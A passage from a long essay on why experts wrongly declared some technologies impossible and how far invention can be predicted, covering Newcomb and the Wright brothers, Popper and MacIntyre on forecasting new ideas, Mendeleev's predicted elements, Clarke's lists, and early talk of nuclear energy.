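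The law does cause trouble in the structure, because the load on a beam grows with the weight, by *k*³, while the beam's cross-section grows by only *k*², so the stress in every part is *k* times as great. According to Monash University, Langley gave too much time to propulsion and too little to these added stresses. His machine fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again in December. In 1914 it made short flights, and its defenders announced that Langley had built the first machine capable of carrying a man. *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* disputes that it could have flown as he left it in 1903.

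Builders can avoid much of the difficulty by changing the proportions as the machine grows. They can add wing area without making every part thicker, or brace the structure differently. An Airbus A380 weighs about 1,600 times as much at take-off as the Wrights' first aeroplane but has only about 18 times the wing area, and it flies nearly twenty times as fast.

Newcomb came to accept both points. He wrote a second article for *The Independent*, which Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, and later merged the two articles into a chapter of *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He explained that a tilted plane can carry any weight if it moves fast enough. He also conceded to Alexander Graham Bell that the cube law applies only to machines "on the same model", and that a builder could avoid it by combining many small machines, but he asked how anyone would apply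 their combined forces.

He also could not see how an aeroplane would land at the speed it needed to stay up. He imagined a flat wing ten feet square, which would have to travel at a few hundred feet per second to carry a man. The Wrights' wings were curved and had five times that area, and they carried the whole machine at about 45 feet per second. His difficulty came from choosing such a small wing.

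Despite these concessions, Newcomb concluded that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could achieve long-distance flight, and that the case was as complete as a physical demonstration could be. The short hops of 1903 did not refute this claim, because they covered too little distance. In October 1905 the Wrights flew 39 kilometres in circles near Dayton, Ohio, in a machine of wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine. Few people believed reports of their flights until 1908, which may excuse Newcomb for printing the claim in 1906. When Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opened by quoting Newcomb's claim.

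Experts disagreed about the aeroplane around 1900. George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, shared Newcomb's view, but Bell, Chanute and Langley did not. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine article, defended Langley after his machine crashed. Those who had built gliders and models were generally more hopeful.

### What the Wright brothers added

The engine was the least remarkable part of the Wrights' machine.

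| Engine | Power | Weight | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley's proposed steam engine, 1809 | 1 hp | About 160 lb, with fuel and water for an hour | 160 |
| Stringfellow's steam engine, 1868 | 1.1 hp | 13 lb, without fuel or water | 12 |
| Manly's petrol engine for Langley, 1903 | 52 hp | About 200 lb | 4 |
| The Wrights' petrol engine, 1903 | 12 hp | About 180 lb | 15 |

Stringfellow's figure makes his engine look better than it was, because a steam engine also has to carry water and the judges calculated the power from the cylinder's dimensions and an estimated pressure. Manly's engine is a better comparison. It produced almost four times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine, but the machine it drove crashed. The two engines show that by 1903 flight did not require a "new force".

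The Wrights had better data. Their 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables, and Wilbur later recalled telling his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 model wings, and learned that long, narrow wings work better than short, broad ones. They also used their glider results to correct the standard figure for the resistance of air to a flat surface. That figure came from the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton, who had put the resistance on one square foot at one pound when the surface moves at 21 feet per second. By the Wrights' value, it takes about 25.5 feet per second to produce that force, so Smeaton had overstated the force at a given speed by nearly half. Cayley had corrected most of this error in 1809 using a whirling arm, but engineers kept using Smeaton's number.

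The brothers treated a propeller as a wing that moves in a circle, and used their wing data to design propellers that wasted little of the engine's power. This is partly why 12 horsepower was enough.

The Wrights also solved control. Cayley wrote in 1809 that he had "long since accomplished" steadiness and steering, and many later designers assumed that an aeroplane should keep itself level and turn like a boat. The Wrights, who made bicycles, expected the pilot to balance the machine constantly. He twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, which tilted the machine into a turn. In 1902 they added a movable rudder to stop the nose from swinging the wrong way. They then made hundreds of glides to learn to fly before they fitted an engine.

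Arthur's view that only design remained by 1901 is right about lift and propulsion. Control is less clear, because balancing an unstable aircraft by tilting it was a new principle to most people in the field. But the principle was simple enough for any engineer to understand from a sketch, and in 1868 the Englishman Matthew Boulton had patented hinged surfaces to stop an aircraft from rolling. At most, the idea was an unknown unknown to Newcomb, since the concepts needed to understand it were already available.

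Even enthusiasts could not tell which design would succeed. In the University of Houston's *Ahead of its Time*, the historian John Lienhard looks through a journal of aeronautics from 1901 to 1903 and finds that Langley was the favourite. In January 1903 the journal still printed a picture of a man flapping wings by hand. The people who followed the subject most closely expected success but had not noticed the Wrights.

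So the stronger reading of premise 4 fails for the aeroplane of 1900, as it did for the balloon. Newcomb knew the aim and explained the principle well, but he took his own failure to find a workable design as evidence that there was none. The writer Arthur C. Clarke later called this kind of mistake a "failure of nerve".

### The parts of an impossibility verdict

Stated in full, an impossibility verdict is the claim that, given some law of nature, no design in a certain set will achieve the aim with certain resources. Experts usually shorten this to "it cannot be done", which follows only if the set includes every possible design and the resources will never improve.

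*Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009), an essay on a computer science blog, makes the same point about proofs that nobody can break a system. They are only as strong as their assumptions about what an attacker may do. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) traces a similar case in particle physics. In the 1960s, theorists hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with "internal" symmetries, which relate one kind of particle to another. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five stated conditions, that the two could be combined only in a trivial way, and most work on the question stopped.

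Within a few years three groups had combined them anyway. None was trying to, and none of their papers referred to the theorem. Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that the symmetries would be represented by a mathematical structure called a Lie algebra. The three groups used a more general one, the graded Lie algebra, which mathematicians had introduced in the mid-1950s. The theorem is still correct, but it covers fewer cases than its readers supposed. An error of this kind can survive even when someone points it out. Dardashti notes that the mathematician Grete Hermann objected in 1935 to an assumption in John von Neumann's proof about quantum mechanics. In 1963 two physicists who had not heard of her objection still called the proof decisive.

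The same analysis separates the false verdicts on flight from two that have lasted.

| Verdict | Law | Designs it covers | Resources it assumes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb, about 1780: a man cannot hold himself up with wings | Resistance of air to a moving surface | Wings that push squarely against the air | One man's strength; wood, silk and iron | True for those materials; carbon fibre and plastic film changed the answer |
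| Newcomb, 1901–06: known means cannot carry people far through the air | Weight grows as the cube of size, surface as the square | Enlarged copies of one model, or wings too small to land slowly | The metals and engines of his day | False by 1905, because the Wrights used a different design |
| Paris Academy, 1775: perpetual-motion machines are not worth examining | Conservation of energy, which physicists established in the 1840s | Every machine that runs in a cycle | None | Still stands |
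| Geometers: nobody can square the circle | Lindemann's theorem of 1882 | Every construction that the rules allow | Straightedge and compass, fixed by the problem | Still stands |

The laws in the first two rows were good enough for the purpose. Coulomb's calculation did not set a permanent limit, because the resources improved. Newcomb named his resources correctly, since the Wrights used nothing he would have called unknown, and he was wrong only about the designs.

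### Why the other two verdicts have lasted

On 3 May 1775 the Paris Academy voted to examine no more papers on squaring the circle, although nobody had yet proved it impossible. According to Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, it had received more than three hundred such papers since 1686. La Frainaye, a valet to the Duke of Orléans, finally prompted the vote by deriving a value of 256/81 for π from the assumption that the square root of a quantity is an eighth of it. The minute that Jacob quotes mentions only the circle, but she reports that the ban also covered perpetual motion and dividing an angle into three equal parts.

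The Academy gave four reasons for the ban on circle-squaring: James Gregory and Newton had proved a related result; in seventy years, corrections had not persuaded the circle-squarers; a false rumour of large rewards kept the papers coming; and the obsession had ruined families. Only the first reason is mathematical, and it did not settle the question. In 1701 the Academy's *Mémoires* had already remarked that geometers would long ago have called the problem impossible if they were willing to judge without absolute proof.

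Refusing to examine papers is a decision about how to spend time, and a long record of failures can justify it. But the Academy could not have used that record to tell which hopeless-looking projects were truly hopeless, because people had tried to fly for centuries too. According to HistoryNet, the public in the 1890s classed aerial navigation with perpetual motion. The difference became clear after the Academy's decision, when physicists and mathematicians found laws that ruled out every possible attempt at perpetual motion and at squaring the circle.

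Conservation of energy does this for the perpetual-motion machine. When a machine completes a cycle, it returns to the state in which it began, so the energy stored in it is the same as before. The work it has done must equal the energy that has gone in:

*W*<sub>out</sub> = *E*<sub>in</sub>

If no energy went in, the machine has done no work. This argument holds whether the machine contains weights, magnets or water wheels, so neither a cleverer arrangement nor a stronger material can get around it. An inventor would have to show that the law is false, despite all the experiments that support it.

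Eighteenth-century writers had reached the same correct verdict on weaker grounds. *Perpetual Movement*, an article in the first edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, begins its argument with the fact that when bodies act on one another, they gain equal amounts of motion in opposite directions. This is conservation of momentum, which does not by itself rule out a machine that creates energy, because two bodies could fly apart faster and faster while their momenta cancelled out.

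Squaring the circle was ruled out differently, by mathematical proof. The task is to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass and a finite number of steps. Each step can only add, subtract, multiply, divide or take the square root of lengths already drawn. Starting from a length of one, every constructible length is therefore a root of some polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Pierre Wantzel worked out this link between constructions and algebra in 1837. For a circle of radius one, the square must have a side of √π. In 1882 Ferdinand Lindemann proved that π is not a root of any such polynomial. This means √π isn't either, so the square cannot be constructed.

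A better instrument does not help with squaring the circle, because the rules of the problem exclude it. The ancient Greeks could square the circle with a special curve, but that solved a different problem. Flight had no such rules, since people wanted to travel through the air by any means. When Newcomb compared flight to squaring the circle, he overlooked that the geometers' rules gave them a complete list of permitted moves, while he had no complete list of possible flying machines.

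### What birds prove

Birds are the other reason the flight argument does not apply to every supposed impossibility. They show that no law of nature forbids heavier-than-air flight, so any claim that a flying machine is impossible must rest on assumptions about designs or resources, which later inventors can overturn. Perpetual motion has no such natural example. Admirers of Bessler's wheel who cite Newcomb's mistake are comparing a verdict on a few flying machine designs with one on every possible perpetual motion machine.

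Newcomb saw part of this. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* he wrote that the example of the bird "does not prove that man can fly", and strictly he was correct. The heaviest flying birds weigh far less than a man with a machine, and a bird has muscles and nerves that no engineer could copy. An existence proof shows only that the same feat is possible at the same size and with the same materials. To go further, someone has to calculate how the example scales, as Cayley tried to do from his rooks, or build something larger. Langley's model of 1896 was a second existence proof, closer to a man-carrying aeroplane because it flew with a metal engine instead of muscles and had no brain on board to control it.

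The lack of an existence proof shows much less. Nothing in nature sends messages along a copper wire, yet the telegraph worked. An existence proof also doesn't show when a technology will arrive. Birds were as good a proof that flight was possible in Roger Bacon's time as in Newcomb's, more than six centuries later.

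## Can anyone predict an idea that nobody has had?

Neither the balloon nor the aeroplane supports the stronger reading of premise 4, that nobody in the experts' position could have thought of the machine. Some philosophers have argued for a similar claim on logical rather than historical grounds. They hold that predicting a new idea is impossible because anyone who could state the idea would already have it.

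### Popper's argument

The best-known version comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, his name for the view that history follows laws from which one can work out its future course. One of his main targets was Karl Marx, who thought that capitalism must give way to socialism. Richard McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes five steps from Popper's preface:

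1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it fails.

Popper thought step 2 was convincing on its own. If knowledge grows at all, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. Anyone who had understood in 1957 what the internet would be and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957.

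The word "only" makes Popper's sentence true by definition. If people will know something only tomorrow, nobody can state it in full today. But someone today may still be able to say a good deal about it. In 1716 the astronomer Edmond Halley explained how to find the distance to the sun by timing Venus as it crossed the sun's face in 1761. Astronomers made the observations in 1761 and again in 1769, and Jérôme Lalande, who later dismissed human flight, used them to calculate a distance of 153 million kilometres. This was about 2 per cent too high, while Halley had expected an error of only 0.2 per cent. He was too hopeful about the accuracy, but he had predicted what astronomers would be able to learn, and when, forty-five years ahead and without knowing the answer.

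A defender of Popper can fairly reply that a measurement involves no new idea. But if step 2 covers only new ideas, step 3 no longer fully follows, because history also depends on measurements and on the spread of existing ideas. New ideas often take years to have much effect, as penicillin did, so they may matter little to a five-year forecast but a great deal to a fifty-year one.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food. The example is a little unfair to Malthus, who allowed for better farming without saying what the improvements would be. He assumed that every twenty-five years farmers could at best add an amount equal to their 1798 output, while an unchecked population would double. After a century there would be sixteen times as many people and five times as much food.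 His rate for food was too low, but he could have chosen a higher one without any idea of artificial fertiliser.

Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. It still allows economists to predict what will happen under stated conditions. *Can we predict the future course of history?* compares this with a distinction drawn by Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history. Turchin separates scientific predictions, which test a theory, from prophecies, which state unconditionally what will happen. Popper's exemption for conditional predictions is therefore little help to a technology forecaster who names a machine and a date.

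Peter Urbach published the paper *Is Any of Popper's Arguments Against Historicism Valid?* in 1978. McDonough himself objects that step 1 concerns human knowledge in general, while step 2 concerns only scientific knowledge. He accepts that the argument defeats Marx, who claimed to have found scientific laws, but thinks it fails against Oswald Spengler, who claimed an intuitive grasp of how civilisations rise and decline. This defence of Spengler has a major drawback, because nobody else can check an intuition until the events have happened. A more serious difficulty for Popper than McDonough's objection is that step 1 is itself a generalization about history. To apply it to the future, Popper has to forecast that knowledge will keep growing and keep mattering.

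### Can a predictor predict itself?

Popper admitted that finding step 2 convincing did not prove it, so he offered a formal argument that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results". The full version appeared in *The Open Universe* (1982).

Suppose a computer tries to calculate exactly what it will have worked out by noon tomorrow. It must start from a description of its own present state and simulate every step it will take until noon, including the steps of this calculation. Simulating those steps takes at least as long as performing them, so the computer cannot have the answer before noon. Popper applied the same reasoning to a society of predictors who exchange results. If he was right, the world's scientists cannot jointly calculate what they will discover.

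A related argument does not depend on speed. Someone asks a computer whether a lamp will be on at noon, and wires the lamp to do the opposite of whatever the computer announces. The computer cannot announce a correct answer, however powerful it is and even if every event in the universe has a cause. Izolda Takács, who traces the paradox of self-prediction to Popper's early writings, concludes that no all-knowing predictor could exist. The lamp supports only the weaker conclusion that prediction can fail when the forecast affects the outcome. An observer who knew the wiring and kept quiet could still predict the lamp.

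Forecasts about society affect outcomes. McDonough points out that factory owners learned from Marx's books what might cause a revolution, which helped them prevent one. A forecast of a new technology can instead help bring it about, by drawing money and talent to the problem.

Neither argument rules out a partial prediction. A mathematician who sets a computer to calculate the trillionth decimal digit of π doesn't know the digit until the calculation ends, but she can often estimate when that will be. She also knows that the result will be one of ten digits, and she can reasonably give each a 10 per cent chance.

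### MacIntyre's wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre attended Popper's lectures as a student, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. He lectured on unpredictability in 1972. *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021), a blog post about that lecture, summarizes his thesis as the claim that nobody can predict social events the way one might predict physical ones.

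In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre borrowed Popper's argument and told it as a story. In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains, struggling to find words for a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

MacIntyre was making a claim about radical conceptual innovation, meaning inventions and discoveries that consist mainly in a new concept. His reasoning can be set out like this:

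1. To predict an invention, one must say what it is.
2. If the invention consists in a new concept, saying what it is requires forming that concept.
3. Anyone who has formed the concept has made the invention.
4. So nobody can predict such an invention before someone has made it.

This claim is narrower than Popper's step 2, and better. Halley's prediction doesn't count against it, because Halley already had every concept he needed.

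Premise 1 is open to doubt. The man in the story could have correctly predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy stones, without inventing anything himself. MacIntyre could answer that this is not a prediction of the wheel, since a boat on a canal would fulfil it too. That is true, but a chief planning a stone monument might care only about how much work it takes to move the stones.

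Premise 3 is true of few technologies. Once someone has described a wheel, a good carpenter can try to make one, so the idea seems to be nearly the whole invention. In 1933, by contrast, Leo Szilard could predict nuclear energy from the principle of a chain reaction before anyone had a design. MacIntyre's argument applies fully only when nobody has thought of the principle, or of some further principle that the design depends on.

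Paula Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, read MacIntyre's early position as leaving no room for any social science, and rejected it. MacIntyre is more moderate in *After Virtue*, where he accepts that much of social life is predictable, partly because people can know statistical regularities, such as colds being more common in winter, without knowing their causes. He does not apply this to inventions, but the wheel story doesn't prevent anyone from counting how often people solve problems of a certain kind.

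### What remains open to prediction

The logical argument therefore rules out stating a new idea in full before anyone has had it, but forecasters can still predict that someone will solve a problem. Such a prediction needs other grounds, such as an existence proof or a record of partial success. Those grounds can be poor, but judging them is a matter of evidence rather than logic.

Since any solution must achieve the aim, a forecaster can also say part of what it will do, and sometimes what it will require. In 1830, Navier could ask for a much lighter motor without knowing how it would work. Other effects depend on the principle the solution works on. Someone in 1890 who predicted a powerful new source of energy would have been right about nuclear power, but could not have warned anyone about radioactive waste.

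It is also logically possible to predict when a problem will be solved. Halley could predict the date of a comet's return because orbits are regular. But a forecaster who doesn't know the principle behind a technology has no parts to count and no prototype to measure, so he must rely on the pace of earlier work or guess. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments are also compatible with assigning a probability to a solution, although it is hard to say what that probability should be based on.

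### Mendeleev's missing elements

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev gave a famous partial description of future knowledge. In 1869 he arranged the known elements mainly by atomic weight, in a table that grouped elements with similar chemistry. To keep the pattern, he had to leave gaps, which he inferred belonged to undiscovered elements. In 1871 he described several of these, naming each after a known element in its group with the prefix *eka*, Sanskrit for "one".

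Mendeleev estimated the missing elements' properties from those of their neighbours. The gap for eka-silicon had silicon (atomic weight 28) above it, tin (118) below, and zinc (65) and arsenic (75) to the sides. The average of these four weights is 71.5, and he predicted 72.

| Predicted element | Found as | Atomic weight: predicted, actual | Density in grams per cubic centimetre: predicted, actual |
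|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | Gallium, 1875 | 68, 69.7 | About 6, 5.9 |
| Eka-boron | Scandium, 1879 | 44, 45.0 | 3.5, 3.9 (for the oxide) |
| Eka-silicon | Germanium, 1886 | 72, 72.6 | 5.5, 5.3 |
| Eka-manganese | Technetium, 1937 | 100, about 98 | None given here |

Mendeleev also gave the formulas of compounds that nobody had made, and suggested that chemists would find eka-aluminium with a spectroscope, which identifies an element by the light it gives off. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found the element, gallium, that way. He first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev, who had never seen the metal, told him to purify his sample and try again, and the new figure was 5.9. *Prediction and the Periodic Table* describes gallium as the first element whose existence and properties anyone had correctly predicted before it was discovered. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal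 in 1882, before germanium was discovered.

Mendeleev could not say when anyone would find the elements he had predicted. Gallium took four years and technetium took sixty-six, though he predicted both from the same table. Technetium took so long because every form of it is radioactive and almost none survives on Earth, so physicists had to make it. Nobody knew of radioactivity in 1871. Mendeleev also did not foresee that gallium would melt in a warm hand, or that engineers would make transistors from germanium.

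Mendeleev also did not know why the table worked. Blinder notes in *Filling the Gaps in Mendeleev's Periodic Table* (2011) that chemists now order the elements by atomic number, which is more fundamental than weight. The atomic number is the number of protons in the nucleus, and nobody had the idea of a nucleus in 1871, so Mendeleev predicted the elements without the concept that explains them.

The same method led Mendeleev to errors elsewhere. Some of his predictions for heavier elements failed because he did not recognise the lanthanides, a run of similar metals that does not fit the pattern he was using. His 1871 table also had no gap for argon, which William Ramsay and Lord Rayleigh discovered in 1894, because the whole column it belongs to was missing. Mendeleev at first suspected that argon was a form of nitrogen. Late in life he proposed elements lighter than hydrogen, which do not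 exist, including one that was supposed to be the ether that carried light.

Mendeleev's success refutes Popper's step 2 if that step means that nobody can predict any future scientific knowledge. It doesn't refute MacIntyre's claim, because "element", "atomic weight" and "oxide" were familiar terms in 1871, and Mendeleev already had the radical new idea, the periodic law. He predicted more knowledge of a kind that he could describe. He failed to predict argon's column of the periodic table, which was a better test of foresight about the unfamiliar.

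### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, uses history rather than logic to reach a conclusion close to premise 5 of the flight argument, that experts cannot list the ideas they lack. His book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) is about what he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives.

Scientists often support a theory by elimination, which Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all the competing alternatives. This works only if the list includes every serious alternative. Stanford takes up a question from the physicist Pierre Duhem: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

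According to Votsis's review, Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the ones they held. Later scientists thought of and accepted those theories. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, at least to their most fundamental theories.

Stanford takes his main cases from biology. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's traits to the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both grow from the same inherited material. His cousin Francis Galton proposed this within a few years, so the idea can hardly have been unthinkable in 1868. Like Lalande with the balloon, Darwin missed something his contemporaries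 could have described to him.

The main answer to Stanford is selective realism, the view that one should believe only those parts of a theory that account for its success. *Author-meets-critics* (2008), a reply in *Philosophical Studies*, compares his argument with an older one, the pessimistic induction, which infers from the failure of past theories that present ones will fail too. It claims that a good answer to the older argument would also answer Stanford's. If the successful parts of old theories usually survive in their successors, an unconceived rival need not overturn everything that scientists now believe. For example, the groups and most of the gaps in Mendeleev's table survived when physicists replaced atomic weight with atomic number. But it is hard to identify the lasting parts in advance, and Mendeleev would probably have counted atomic weight among them.

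Other critics say that past scientists missed later theories for reasons specific to their circumstances. In *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, Sample responds by asking what scientists ought to do about alternatives they have not thought of. The same question applies to verdicts that something is impossible, which also often rely on eliminating alternatives.

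Some defenders of current theories reply that science now has far more people and better ways of searching. Stanford answered, in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, that professional careers, peer review and large projects discourage unorthodox theories. Both effects are plausible, and counting scientists does not show which is stronger.

In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Moti Mizrahi applies the same kind of induction to philosophers, arguing that they have repeatedly failed to think of serious objections to their own views, so we should doubt Stanford's view as well. Fabio Sterpetti defended Stanford, and Mizrahi (2019) replied in *An absurd consequence of Stanford's new induction over the history of science* that the problem remains. If Mizrahi is right, Stanford's induction proves too much, and anyone who uses premise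 5 to dismiss all expert judgement has the same problem, because their own judgement is open to the same doubt.

Stanford's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the broad version of Popper's step 2. He predicts that there are serious ideas nobody has had and that scientists may come to accept some of them. He couldn't predict this if nobody could say anything about future knowledge. But his prediction gives no hint of what the ideas are, and a new theory need not lead to a new machine. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but aircraft designers still use Newton's. The engineers who built GPS, however, had to use Einstein's to correct its clocks.

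## Which technologies were imagined in advance, and which were not?

People can predict, without contradiction, that someone will solve a problem, but we need historical evidence to tell whether they have made such predictions about real technologies. The best-known attempt to sort technologies by whether they were imagined in advance comes from Arthur C. Clarke, a British science-fiction writer who described communication satellites in 1945, before anyone could launch one.

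### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Clarke (1962) divided mistaken claims that something is impossible into two kinds in *Hazards of Prophecy*, two chapters of his book *Profiles of the Future*. In a failure of nerve, such as Newcomb's, the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot see what conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and he does not admit that it might exist.

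Arsov (2025) gives a good example of the first kind in *Quotes*, a set of extracts from the book's 1999 edition. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that nobody could send a projectile to the moon. To escape the earth, it must travel at seven miles per second, and at that speed each gram has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. Bickerton concluded that the explosive could not lift even itself out of the earth's gravity.

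His numbers were right, but the fuel does not have to escape Earth's gravity along with the payload. A rocket burns most of its fuel near the ground and leaves it behind, so the energy from many grams of fuel can go into one gram of payload. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had already worked this out, and a Soviet rocket hit the moon in 1959.

Clarke thought such failures were more moral than intellectual, because the critics lacked the courage to believe their own equations. But Bickerton seems to have made an ordinary mistake. He assumed, without noticing, a design in which the fuel travels all the way with the payload.

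Clarke was also hard on Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research. In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that nobody knew how to build a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a city, and that nobody would for a very long time. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental rocket in August 1957, less than twelve years later. Bush had some grounds for expecting a delay, but he was wrong to advise the public to leave such rockets out of their thinking.

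Clarke's main example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Astronomers learned it with the spectroscope, which spreads light into its colours. Each element absorbs and gives off its own set of colours, so the colours in starlight show which elements the star contains. Clarke excused Comte, writing that "no one could have imagined" the instrument.

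That is too generous to Comte, because the clues were in print when he wrote. By 1815 Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, and he later saw lines in the light of bright stars. In 1826 William Henry Fox Talbot suggested that the spectrum of a flame could reveal which substances were in it. Comte did lack the explanation that connected these observations, because it only came in 1859. Whether his mistake was a failure of nerve or of imagination depends on how many of the relevant facts one thinks he had.

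### Clarke's two lists

Clarke also drew up two lists, each with sixteen entries in the 1999 edition. The "unexpected" list includes X-rays, nuclear energy, radio and television, photography, sound recording, transistors, lasers, relativity and quantum mechanics. As far as he knew, nobody had foreseen any of these very long before it arrived. The "expected" list contains ideas that people had entertained for hundreds or thousands of years, such as flying machines, submarines, spaceships, telephones, death rays, immortality, teleportation and telepathy.

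About seven of the sixteen expected items exist: cars, flying machines, steam engines, submarines, spaceships, telephones and the transmutation of one element into another. Death rays and artificial life are arguable, and the other seven are still fantasy. Clarke knew this and called the list deliberately provocative. Every item on the unexpected list exists, because Clarke included only things that people had already achieved or discovered. He had little choice, since nobody can list inventions that no one has imagined or made. The two lists therefore cannot show whether expected inventions are more or less likely to be made than unexpected ones.

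Several of the unexpected items are natural phenomena or scientific theories rather than technologies: relativity, quantum mechanics and the ionosphere (an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere). To expect them, someone would have needed to predict a scientific discovery, which is harder than wishing for a useful machine.

Most of the expected items are also described by what they do, while many of the unexpected ones are described by how they work. This difference in wording affects the sorting more than any real difference between the inventions does. Clarke listed lasers as unexpected and death rays as expected, although a powerful laser is the nearest thing to a death ray that anyone has built. He also listed nuclear energy as unexpected and transmutation as expected, although a reactor turns uranium into other elements as it runs. An invention with an old aim and a new principle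 could go on either list.

The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* notes that Clarke does not seem to have used any data. It suggests that he was really asking whether an invention would baffle a brilliant person from the past, such as Leonardo da Vinci, which is a different question from whether anyone foresaw it. Photography is on the unexpected list, but Leonardo could probably have followed an explanation of it, because he knew that light entering a dark room through a small hole casts an image on the wall.

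Two of the unexpected items also have forerunners in French fiction. Cyrano de Bergerac's voyage to the moon, published in 1657, describes books that the owner listens to instead of reading. In 1760 Tiphaigne de la Roche described a canvas with a sticky coating that kept the image of whatever stood in front of it. Neither writer knew how to make these things, but most people who dreamed of flying didn't know how to do it either.

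The Technium proposes that an invention seems expected when it has a familiar analogy, such as the horse-drawn carriage for the car. By this test, the World Wide Web was expected, because people had long wanted a universal library. But a defender of Popper's argument chose the internet as an example of something nobody could have described in 1957. Analogies are easy to find once an invention exists, so this test is vulnerable to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known.

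### Nuclear energy before 1933

Clarke's classification of nuclear energy as unexpected is especially doubtful, because scientists had discussed it in public for almost forty years. In *Nuclear Fission*, the historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) collected what these scientists said.

Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896. In 1902 Frederick Soddy, a chemist who worked with Ernest Rutherford in Montreal, commented on the enormous energy that radioactive substances give off. In 1903 he called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. That same year, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. This was an existence proof that atoms can release energy, though only at a slow natural rate. Rutherford wrote in 1904 that anyone who learned to control the rate could get an enormous amount of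 energy from a small quantity of matter.

The aim was therefore clear within eight years of Becquerel's discovery. Soddy also came close to naming the missing principle. In lectures after he returned to England in 1903, he pointed out that atoms differ from chemical explosives because the break-up of one radioactive atom does not set off another, but he did not suggest how anyone might make it do so.

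H. G. Wells used Soddy's work in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). In the story, a scientist learns in 1933 how to trigger radioactivity in heavy elements. Atomic engines follow, and in the 1950s countries at war destroy one another's cities with atomic bombs. The bombs go on exploding for weeks because they contain an imaginary element whose natural decay has been sped up. Wells described the aim and some of the consequences well, but real bombs and reactors do not work by speeding up natural decay.

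Rutherford said in April 1914 that the idea of harnessing atomic energy did "not at present seem at all promising". Others were more hopeful but disagreed about the date. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps soon or perhaps in a century. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected success only after people had travelled to the moon. The first reactor ran more than 25 years before the first moon landing.

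The physicist Robert Millikan thought there was little to hope for or fear from atomic energy. He argued from good measurements that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, and that these elements make up less than one per cent of all matter. As Badash and colleagues point out, one per cent of what miners can reach is still a very large amount. Millikan also ignored fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which Arthur Eddington had proposed in 1920 as the source of the sun's heat.

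### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's chain reaction

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is a tiny unit of energy suited to single atoms), but only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. If each proton carries a million electronvolts, the experimenter supplies 100 million million electronvolts for each split and gets back 17 million, about a six-millionth as much.

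On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that people who expected power from the transformation of atoms were talking "moonshine". Reports of his words differ. The version that Badash and colleagues quote is limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The version from *The Times*, which Today in Science History reproduces, has no such limit. Backreaction (2011) defends the remark as perfectly reasonable for proton beams, which were the subject of the talk. Clarke counted it as a failure of imagination, but the limited version does not fit his definition, because it allows that someone might discover a missing fact.

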